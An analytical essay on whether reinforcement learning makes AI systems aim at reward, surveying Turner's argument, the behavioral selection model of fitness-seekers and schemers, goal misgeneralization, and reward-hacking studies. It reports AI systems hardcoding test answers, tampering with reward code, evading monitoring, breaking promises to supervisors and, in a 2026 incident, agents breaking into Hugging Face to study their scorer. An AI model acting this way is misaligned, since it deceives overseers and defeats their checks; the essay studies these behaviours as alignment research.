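Their example has three states. In the common state the agent gets a reward of 0, and each attempt to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward *M* and returns it to the common state. The person wants the agent to keep cycling through the three states.

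Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1/98. A full round takes 100 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the agent 5 for being at the instrumental goal. The agent gets 5 per step if it stays there, but only about 105 per round, or 1.05 per step, if it keeps going round. The policy that scores highest therefore goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves. By the person's own standard, it earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

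Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with any degree of conflation, however slight, if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. But for a given task, there is usually some degree of conflation small enough to do no harm. With the numbers above, just over 2 per cent is enough to cause this, while at 1 per cent the best policy still goes round. Reward functions are most at risk when the agent can't return often to the states that matter but can stay in a state that merely leads to them.

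Engineers sometimes deliberately reward an agent for the means to a goal, because it learns faster if it gets rewards before it reaches the goal. Sutton and Barto warn against this, since a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with reward functions that a program learns from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which reason she had might cook more vegetables when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream.

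A common method learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and people judge it by its reward plus the value of the state it ends in, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward function. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two.

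Marklund and colleagues' best practical example comes from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function gave high scores for climbing, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. They also imagine two cases outside games. An AI therapist for people with compulsions might repeatedly get a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute but never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient would bring it no more reward. And an AI system that earned reward for each step towards being switched off might stay on to keep taking those steps.

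The proof that slight conflation is enough covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict for real systems. They also cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell for rewarding progress without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gains points for approaching the goal and loses them for moving away, so it gets nothing for standing still on a ladder.

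The agent on the ladder is a better model of Mill's miser than a value learner that spends its coins. But the theorems are about which policy scores highest. They would hold whether the policy planned to stay on the rung or had only acquired a strong tendency to stop there, so they don't show that the agent wants to be on the rung the way the miser wants his gold.

Reinforcement learning algorithms may help explain where human ends come from. Marklund and colleagues mention work on evolved reward functions. On this account, we desire food and play for their own sake because creatures with such desires learned faster what helped them survive and reproduce. If so, we desire as ends some things that natural selection favoured only as means.

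### Love, science and cheese

People may have an innate reward response to things like food and sex, and value everything else because it predicts such rewards. If so, a mathematician's love of a proof looks like the agent's attachment to its coin. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, de Font-Reaulx (2026) objects that this view would make science and love "merely instrumental", and notes that people have long made the same objection to psychological hedonism.

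De Font-Reaulx thinks the trouble comes from treating reward as both a simple signal that the brain can learn from and the thing the agent is ultimately trying to get. A mouse learns from such a signal when it hears a sound, gets some cheese and comes to value the sound. But if the signal were also what the agent is ultimately trying to get, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. Yet we think there is something wrong with a person who scrolls through her phone compulsively, and on reflection she can often stop. Some researchers instead identify reward with achieving the goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem. De Font-Reaulx replies that acquiring a goal is itself a kind of learning, so we would still have to say what that learning was aimed at.

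His objection is strongest against a planner that aims at the signal. Such a planner would stay with its partner only as long as it predicted more signal from staying than from leaving, so its love would be a means. A policy gradient agent that is attached to someone has no further aim that the attachment serves. The value learner lies between the two. It stores a prediction of reward for being with its partner, but it doesn't believe that she is a way to get cheese, and it can't reason from one to the other. Its attachment would fade if the rewards stopped, but as LaFollette saw, that kind of dependence doesn't make the person a means. So standard learning theory makes love merely instrumental only if we add a claim about what the agent's stored values are for.

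De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind uses reward signals as evidence to estimate a quantity he calls basic value, and that this quantity is what it tries to get. In the same way, we use light on the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but our judgment is about the tree, not the retina. On this view, a reward signal that we know to be artificial is like an optical illusion, so there is no point in producing one. Other evidence can also change what we want. Someone who reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories may want it less without having tasted it again, which is hard to explain if only rewards can change values. The estimates can also be wrong in ways that no amount of experience would correct, for example if basic value depended on healthy eating but the signal responded to sugar.

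This explains well why someone might refuse the button, but it is less clear that it can account for love. On de Font-Reaulx's theory every motive aims at expected basic value, so a mother who wants her daughter to flourish has the same aim as a man who wants a sandwich. Like Kant's hedonist, she should accept anything else she expected to provide as much of it. De Font-Reaulx could answer that basic value is only whatever quantity regulates motivation, so a mother who refuses every exchange must estimate that nothing else has as much of it. But then her refusal can't count against the theory, and we would need a way to measure her estimates before she chose, just as we needed one for Schlick's most pleasant idea.

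## Whether a policy shaped by past reward will aim at future reward

REINFORCE makes a delivery robot more likely to repeat whatever earned it a point, whether or not the robot has a concept of points. Many people who think about advanced AI have nevertheless expected a sufficiently clever robot trained this way to want points, and to take over the machinery that awards them if it could. Alex Turner believed something like this even after writing a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he argued that it doesn't follow from how training works and is probably false.

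### Turner's argument

The core of the argument has three premises:

1. Reward affects a policy during training by changing the numbers in its network.
2. The change strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded action, so the policy is more likely to act that way in similar situations.
3. Those computations need not represent reward.

It follows that training by reward need not produce a policy that aims at reward.

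Turner gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in his brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. He may have thought that seeing his friends would be fun, or that the pizza shop was nearby, and neither thought is about reward. If he had instead been thinking how rewarding the pizza would be, the bite would have strengthened that thought, and after enough such meals he would more often act for the sake of reward.

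Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something an agent must like. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and the robot later finds out what the button does. The robot can predict that pressing the button itself would make it more likely to do so again, but Turner asks why it would want that. The button has strengthened the robot's thoughts about trash, but never its thoughts about the button.

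Like hedonism of the past, this view explains behavior by past reinforcement, but it does not appeal to pleasure. As in Troland's theory, the agent's history of reinforcement leaves open what the agent aims at. Like Garson, he applies the idea to aims as well as responses, since reward may strengthen something like a desire for trash to be in the bin.

In November 2022 Turner weakened his second premise, that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, saying that this isn't true in general. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and changes the network in doing so. This can strengthen old thoughts, but it can also create new ones, such as the thought that one shouldn't buy pizza when nearly full. The conclusion still holds, because a new thought need not be about reward either, but it becomes harder to argue that a policy that has never acted on a thought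 about reward won't start to.

### From "need not" to "will not"

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward (in his example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward). This defines a reward-seeking policy by its choices, and Turner says such a policy need not represent reward at all. OpenAI uses a narrower definition, in which a reward-seeking model represents its grader (the person or program that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A policy that took reward without the task purely from habit could be reward-seeking by Turner's definition but not by OpenAI's.

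Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal mainly and for its own sake, though they may have a weaker, secondary desire for it. He also concludes that engineers should stop treating a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. An engineer who gives a robot a point for each piece of trash in the bin should ask what the points will strengthen, not whether the world with the most points would be good.

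The premises show only that a policy need not aim at reward, but Turner has further arguments for the stronger prediction. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward, but he points out that the agent would have to try everything. A real robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. If these proofs applied to us, and a sufficiently rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, we would eventually travel there to take it.

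Turner also expects a robot to care about trash before it cares about reward. By the time the robot understands the reward button, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button and leave the trash on the floor, so it will decide not to. He thinks people usually avoid wireheading, or stimulating their own reward systems directly, for the same reason. They care about things like their dogs and don't want to become people who care only about the stimulation.

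In a footnote to the essay, Turner concedes that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. If we substitute pleasure for reward, most people are reward-seeking about pizza by his own definition, though he warns that he doesn't know how pleasure is related to reward signals in the brain. The same people would presumably not give up their dogs for the pleasure of having a dog. Duncker made a similar contrast between wanting wine and wanting a cause to win. This contrast suggests that one learning process can leave a creature with some aims that are for pleasure and others that are not.

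In a note added in September 2023, Turner wrote that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, including REINFORCE and the later PPO. "Model-free" means that the algorithm does not itself plan with a model of the world.

### Chess programs and slot machines

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that a wide range of algorithms do target reward, and that the essay is wrong even about the methods Turner's note mentions.

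One of Gwern's examples is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and Go by looking ahead and using a neural network to judge the positions where its search stops. Gwern thinks of the network as a shortcut. The longer the program searches, the less the network's mistakes matter, and the closer its choices come to those that would earn the most reward. In Go, winning by half a point earns the same reward as winning by fifty. Programs that search this way are known for giving up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, which a program that had merely learned to favor territory would not do.

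Turner replied that most of the program's ability comes from the trained network, not from searching all the way to the reward. The network may have learned to value something that coincided with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces.

Gwern is right that a program does not have queens as its goal if it sacrifices its queen whenever its search shows that this will win. But AlphaZero does aim at winning, in the way that a planner can aim at sucrose. Its search covers positions on a board, none of which include the computer that records the result, so it has no plan to change the recorded score instead of playing.

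His other example counts more strongly against Turner's prediction, because it uses REINFORCE itself. Suppose a slot machine has two arms, and only the left one pays. If an engineer trains a simple network to pick the left arm, stops the training and then makes the right arm pay instead, the network will keep picking the left, much like the policy with two levers.

Now she trains a network with a memory, feeding it a record of its past rewards and occasionally swapping which arm pays. After training ends and the network's weights are fixed, she swaps the arms again. The network picks the wrong arm perhaps five times, then switches to the right one. If she had also given it an input showing which arm would pay, it would have learned to use that input and could have switched without making any unrewarded choices. The training algorithm uses only past rewards, but it has produced a policy that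 adjusts to where the reward will be.

Gwern's example shows that a policy gradient can teach a network to represent reward, because a network that keeps track of reward earns more, but it doesn't show that the network aims at reward. Gwern points out that a one-line rule could replace the network by repeating the last choice after enough recent rewards and switching otherwise. Such a rule responds to reward without aiming at it. The task also consists only of getting reward, so the network never has to choose between the reward and the task.

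Others argue that capable agents will plan, and that the better they plan, the more strictly they will pursue reward. On this view, people also pursue reward, but inefficiently, because they predict it poorly. But planning helps an agent get whatever it wants, which need not be reward. If a robot wants parcels delivered to the right doors, better predictions will help it deliver more of them correctly.

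### What training is for

Researchers train agents to increase the reward they earn, and would use another algorithm if theirs didn't find policies that earned a lot of it. It may therefore seem strange to deny that the agents aim at reward.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points out that the people who design the algorithms clearly do want a system that maximizes reward. The post accepts a narrow version of Turner's claim, that a policy trained by current methods will not necessarily act to maximize the reward function. But it suggests that the designers' efforts may make such behavior more likely. For example, a policy trained with Dreamer, an algorithm built to learn many kinds of task well, to find cheese in a maze might look more like a reward maximizer than one trained by researchers who only needed something to study.

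A policy shaped by past reward may aim at future reward, but the purpose of the training doesn't establish that it does. A breeder who wants prizes may select sheepdogs that go on to win many of them, without any dog wanting a prize. Her goal explains which dogs she keeps, but we have to look at the dogs to find out what they want.

The same post describes a thought experiment in which aliens capture a person and train him to predict the next words of alien texts. Whenever he gets one wrong, they operate on his brain to make the right answer more likely. One day an instructor leaves a card with the answers where he can see it. He copies them, perhaps with a few deliberate mistakes, and the aliens conclude that they have trained a brilliant predictor. The captive wants a high score only because it will end the surgery.

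A policy might similarly seek reward to stop further training from changing its other aims. One reader objected that the captive already had desires when the aliens caught him, whereas an AI system starts without any. This objection is good for a network with random weights but weaker for a language model, which has learned to imitate much human writing, including writing by people with plans, before it receives any reward.

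### Many motives with the same score

In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect reward-seeking whatever the purpose of training. If a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will usually earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time.

Turner had already replied to a simpler version of this argument. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He also asked why we should expect an early robot to think about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room where it works.

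An invented example shows how much this reply establishes. A company trains a delivery robot on 1,000 addresses. A camera at each address awards a point when it detects a parcel, but 20 of the cameras point at the neighbour's step. After training, the company replaces the cameras with customer signatures.

| What the robot is after | Points in training | What it does once customers sign |
|---|---|---|
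| Parcels at the right doors | 980 | Delivers to the right doors |
| Parcels in front of cameras | 1,000 | Leaves parcels in front of the old cameras |
| Points | 1,000 | Gets signatures, or forges them if that is easier |
| Staying in use so that it can pursue some other goal later | 1,000 | Gets signatures until it can safely pursue the other goal |

If all the cameras had pointed the right way, every robot in the table would have scored 1,000, as Turner's reply implies. The 20 bad cameras give the robot that seeks points a small advantage over the one that wants to deliver parcels. But the robot that wants parcels in front of cameras gets the same advantage, and it need not have any concept of points. So even when the reward is wrong, a perfect score doesn't show that a policy wants reward.

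Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed this idea in December 2025 as the behavioral selection model. They ask which patterns of thought make an AI system behave in ways that cause training to keep those patterns. Mallen restated the model in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, where he describes three kinds of motive that could do equally well. Fitness-seekers want reward, or continued influence over the system's behaviour after training, for its own sake. Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happen to earn reward in training, such as telling users what they want to hear. The robot that likes cameras is a simple kludge.

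Mallen argues that systems that behave identically in training can behave very differently later. A capable system that aims at reward has a reason to look for new ways of getting it, including ways that nobody has seen before. A system with a kludge probably won't pursue those strategies competently. So when a system exploits a mistake in its scoring, as the robot did at the neighbour's step, we still don't know how it will behave later.

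### Why variety might favour reward

A robot that only makes deliveries can get by with a rule about cameras. Suppose the company also trains it to write letters, repair bicycles and play chess, and each task has its own grader with its own mistakes. The robot would need a separate rule for each grader, whereas "find out what earns points and do it" covers them all. An interest in blue walls, Turner's example, doesn't have this advantage because it is no use in a green room. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that training on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, while strengthening each particular skill in only one.

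*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a small mathematical model. A policy's average reward on a task is

*R* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*

where *p* is the probability that it reasons about how to get reward, *S* is its average reward when it does, and *L* is its average reward when it doesn't. A small increase in *p* changes *R* by *S* − *L* times that increase, so training favours reasoning about reward for as long as *S* is greater than *L*.

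Suppose *p* starts at 0.01, *S* at 0.6 and *L* at 0.3. Reasoning about reward yields twice as much reward on average, but the policy does it in only one attempt in a hundred and practises the task directly in the other 99. If direct practice raises *L* to 0.6 while *p* is still small and *S* hasn't changed, training no longer favours reasoning about reward.

The number of tasks matters because practice on one task may carry over to others. A policy that makes 1,000 attempts at one task gets nearly 1,000 chances to improve its skill at that task. If it spreads them over 100 tasks and the skills don't carry over, it gets about 10 chances for each. A tendency to reason about reward that does carry over can grow in all 1,000 attempts. In the model's simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the number of tasks rose, and the rarer it was at the start, the more tasks it took to prevail.

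These results assume that reasoning about reward earns more reward on average at the start of training, and that it transfers to new tasks at least as well as other skills. Nobody has tested whether the model describes real training, though the post proposes measuring its quantities in small language models built for the purpose. Readers also objected that being useful in many tasks doesn't make a skill reward-seeking, since arithmetic is useful in many tasks too. They argued that a robot that wants a high score at chess still has to learn chess, and if wanting the score adds nothing to its skill, there is little reason to expect training to produce that desire.

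Other aims besides reward also apply to every task. A policy might want each of its actions to be strengthened, or want the company to keep using it even if that meant a lower score. Mallen includes such aims under fitness-seeking. The argument from variety supports them about as well as it supports a desire for reward, so it is better evidence for fitness-seeking in general than for any particular form of it.

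### Which aim comes first

Training may also stop before the agent develops the motive that would score highest. In the discussion of Turner's essay, the researcher Steve Byrnes described an agent that has received its first few rewards for completing tasks. It might now want to complete tasks, to get reward, or both, and he thought it was hard to predict which. If it mostly wants to complete tasks, and understands its own situation, it may deliberately avoid trying things that would make it want reward. Richard Ngo added that the agent may simply never happen to try them before training ends.

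Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change it must also be able to foresee the reward, and would pursue it. Cannell assumes that foreseeing a reward is enough to make an agent pursue it, which Turner denies. A man can foresee that heroin would be extremely pleasant and would make him want more, yet refuse it because he wants to bring up his children.

Christiano had a better objection. He thought that an agent would learn to want the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden explained that this condition might hold if reward and task differ only when an AI system seizes control of its own reward, because the system may never discover the difference in training. But if people score its answers, the system can nearly always do slightly better by thinking about which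 answer they will rate highest. The difference is then present from the beginning, as it was with the 20 bad cameras, but it appears in almost every task.

Christiano's condition seems too strong, because training doesn't always eliminate a policy that scores slightly lower. Byrnes pointed out that training methods often favour some kinds of network over others, which can help a policy that earns a little less reward. A policy can also exploit every difference between reward and task without aiming at reward, as the camera robot example shows. Still, a small, constant advantage over a long period of training is a good reason to take reward-seeking seriously, and Turner's premises don't remove it.

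### Two bad inferences

A policy shaped by reward doesn't necessarily aim at reward. Reward shaped the camera robot, but the robot aims to get parcels in front of cameras. Turner makes the same point about evolution, which selected animals for reproducing without making them aim at reproduction. Slote's argument for egoism comes close to the mistake of inferring that people want reward because reward shaped them.

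The fact that reward only shaped a policy also doesn't show that the policy can't want reward. Suppose that on an early run the delivery robot noticed where a bad camera was pointing, worked out that a parcel on the neighbour's step would earn a point, and put it there. The update rule strengthened the reasoning that had earned the point. After many such runs, the robot reasons about points in every situation. Past reward completely explains how it came to aim at future reward. Gwern argues against the same inference by pointing out that natural selection can't plan, yet it produced people who can.

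Turner didn't quite make the second mistake, because he described how a person who thinks about reward while eating pizza could come to want reward. His prediction depended on such thoughts being absent or weak when training begins. That was a reasonable assumption about an untrained network learning to steer a robot. But a language model may have been trained on text about graders and rewards before it receives its first reward, and Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood then that such a model could have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that training on people's ratings may well strengthen them.

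A policy that can represent reward may still not aim at it. A delivery robot could know exactly how the cameras work and never use that knowledge when choosing where to leave a parcel. Training will normally turn the knowledge into an aim only if the robot acts on it and earns more reward as a result. If a desire to deliver parcels would have earned just as many points, the scores are no evidence that the robot wants points, and what it wants will depend on which motives it started with and which were easiest to learn.

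Even a full record of training might not be enough to determine what a system will want later. Mallen says that his model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI system's motives, and that systems may also acquire motives from one another once they can remember and communicate better. People acquire motives in both ways. Through reflection, for example, a man who has always worked for praise may notice this, dislike it, and start trying to do the work for its own sake.

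## What trained AI systems do when reward and task come apart

Suppose a company trains a language model to write programs and scores each program by running five tests on it. A user asks for a function that sorts dates. The model writes one that checks whether its input is one of the five lists in the tests and, if so, returns the correct answer stored for that list. The function gets full marks even though it would fail on other lists.

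The model may only have learned a trick for passing tests. It may seek a high score because it predicts that the company will keep using models that score well. Or it may seek the reward for its own sake. As with the delivery robots, we can't tell which from the score, and a model that wrote a proper sorting function because the user needed one would also get full marks.

We can learn more by changing something relevant to only one of these motives. Just as experimenters devalue a rat's food while it is away from the lever, we could change what the model believes about its reward, without rewarding it for anything new, and then give it another programming task.

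| Why the model writes in the answers | It learns that a careful human reader now decides its reward | It learns that the tests still score it, but the score will affect nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It has a trick for getting past tests | Still writes in the answers | Still writes in the answers |
| It wants the company to keep using it | Writes a proper function | Has no reason to write in the answers |
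| It wants reward for itself | Writes a proper function | Still writes in the answers |

If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. A model that used to want high scores as a means to something else may carry on out of habit, as Adams's rats did, or it may not have believed what we told it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

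An agent running through a level will hit some coins by accident, so scores alone don't show whether it was going for them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of new ones. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it had been in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had found coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level during training could later find them anywhere. So a small difference in reward can change what an agent goes for, but it doesn't always. In another of Langosco's games, a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze.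 When the cheese's position varied a little in training, the mouse still headed for the corner. It relied on the corner less only when the cheese could be quite far from it.

In a third game, the agent behaved something like Mill's miser. It earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the experimenters made keys twice as common as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

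The moved coin still earned 10 points, so the CoinRun agents were running past reward. This is good evidence that training by reward doesn't always produce an agent that reliably pursues reward. But the agents saw only the screen, and their networks had no memory for tracking what had earned reward, so they had no way of thinking about points. The experiment also separated the coin from the end of the level but not from the points, so it can't show whether an agent would prefer the coin or the points.

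### Cheating the test and changing the score

Language models, unlike the CoinRun agents, can think about reward. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that they could game, starting with ones that rewarded flattery. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward. Some models rewrote it without having been trained to, but in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in favour of his prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward for its own sake, since the models could easily have raised their reward and almost never did. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the models had noticed the opportunity each time.

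In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that when they trained models on real coding tasks that allowed cheating, the models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in situations unlike those in training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, followed this up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

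The bad behaviour spreads less if the trainers tell the model that cheating is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still earns reward by cheating, so the reward alone doesn't determine what it learns. This fits Turner's idea that reward strengthens whatever reasoning led to the act, since a model that cheats with permission may not have to think of itself as doing wrong.

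We would expect a reward-seeking model to misbehave mainly where its behaviour is scored, because misbehaviour earns no reward elsewhere. Unscored misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model seeks reward. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a reward-seeking model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 production tasks they knew it could cheat at. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. This pattern fits a model that seeks reward, but a large collection of bad habits triggered only by signs of a test might look much the same.

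Turner replied in 2025 to people who thought such cheating had refuted him. He pointed out that "reward hacking" had covered two kinds of behaviour since 2016. A system may try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Or it may find an unintended way to satisfy the scorer, as the model did when it wrote in the answers for five lists. Turner calls this specification gaming. He thought nearly all observed cheating was specification gaming, whereas his prediction had been about systems that pursue the signal itself.

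He is right that cheating on a test doesn't show that a system wants reward. But a model that always cheats when it could do the work comes close to meeting his 2022 definition, which was based only on choices between reward and task. In 2025 he said he would admit he was wrong only if a system met a stricter standard. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings, and also try to tamper with the reward or deceive whatever assigns it. This makes his prediction easier to check, but a model that cared only about its score and earned it honestly wouldn't count. Anthropic's 80-task model did tamper with its reward in simulations, so it may be the closest to a counterexample, although its trainers had deliberately chosen tasks that rewarded cheating.

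### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment on language models that is close to a devaluation experiment. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewarded and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

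The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles, instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. A model may not believe such a statement, or may treat it as a test. One model that had to choose between a grader's preference and the users' chose the users' because it thought graders would reward this. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe what AI models do, so they give the model no behaviour to copy.

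Early trials showed why the documents had to describe a conflict. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leaders, then gave it documents stating that EU law required list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leaders must support EU law and started writing list comprehensions. A model that learns only what its grader likes might also infer that users like the same things.

Let *p*₁ be the share of programs with list comprehensions after the model learns that the grader wants them and users don't, and let *p*₂ be the share after it learns the reverse. The measure is

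Δ = logit *p*₁ − logit *p*₂

where logit *p* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. If Δ is positive, the model sides with the grader. The logits stop the measure from shrinking when a share is already close to 0 or 1, so a rise from 90 to 99 per cent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 92.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one each to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

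They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. The model's choices between those other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints weren't just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

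A further, higher-stakes experiment tested honesty instead of Python style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other set said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted tasks finished.

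| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and a test in which it could falsify a report gave a similar result. The checkpoint had earned no reward under the new preferences, so a fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain why its honesty varied.

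The method can also distinguish a model that has learned a narrow trick from one with a broader interest in the grader. The safety organisation Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. If a model had learned only to edit test files, documents about loops would have no special effect on it. But for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before it learned to cheat to 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to reward-seeking more readily.

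Together, these are the best results so far for distinguishing a trained trick from an aim that involves the grader. They come mostly from short programming tasks, and the evidence about how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if a new model showed no shift, the documents might be the reason. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose.

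### Why we can't just read the model's reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it sometimes mentions reward. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that o3 increasingly reasoned about how someone outside a task's scenario might score or monitor it, which they called metagaming. In one example, o3 was filling in a survey for a safety board and reasoned about which answers would "maximize final reward". It also searched its files for graders more often as training went on.

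Turner gives four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating the sort of thing AI systems say in the texts it learned from. It may want the reward as a means to something else, or it may want it for its own sake. The o3 transcripts make the first explanation hard to dismiss, since the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

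Models also act on beliefs about graders without mentioning graders. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but reasoned about graders in only 30 to 32 per cent.

When a model doesn't mention reward, that is hard to interpret too. On a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the end of o3's capability training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The released model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to think about graders without writing it down. OpenAI's researchers said they could not yet tell which.

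Researchers can sometimes look inside the network instead. Højmark and colleagues describe results from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader and pushed the model's activity away from it. The model then behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is better evidence than anything the model writes because it shows that the representation affects what the model does, though it doesn't show why the model takes the grader into account.

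### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood's chief scientist investigated what the agents had been thinking. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

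Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't complete in the permitted way. They had found another way to produce the answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a transcript check that didn't exist. They were acting on a belief about how they would be scored, and habits that reward had built would not easily explain such elaborate and novel plans.

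The finding about the agents' motives is less certain than the finding about their actions. It rests partly on the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer or see its code, and about 30 seemed mainly to want solutions or other agents' records. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often made mistakes and tended to accept an agent's own account of what it was doing.

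Even if the classification is right, an agent could want to understand a scorer without wanting reward, because knowing how the scoring works would help it pass, whatever its reason for wanting to pass. A benchmark score is also reward in the technical sense only if someone uses it for training.

Some of the agents' behaviour counts against the idea that each wanted only its own high score. Several ran experiments to help other agents, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chance of passing, and some wrote that they would gain nothing from it. Many of these agents, however, thought they had already been disqualified, so they had little to lose. Another agent removed its experiment minutes before submitting its work because the experiment might have made it fail. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents had received some training in working together, which may explain their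 generosity.

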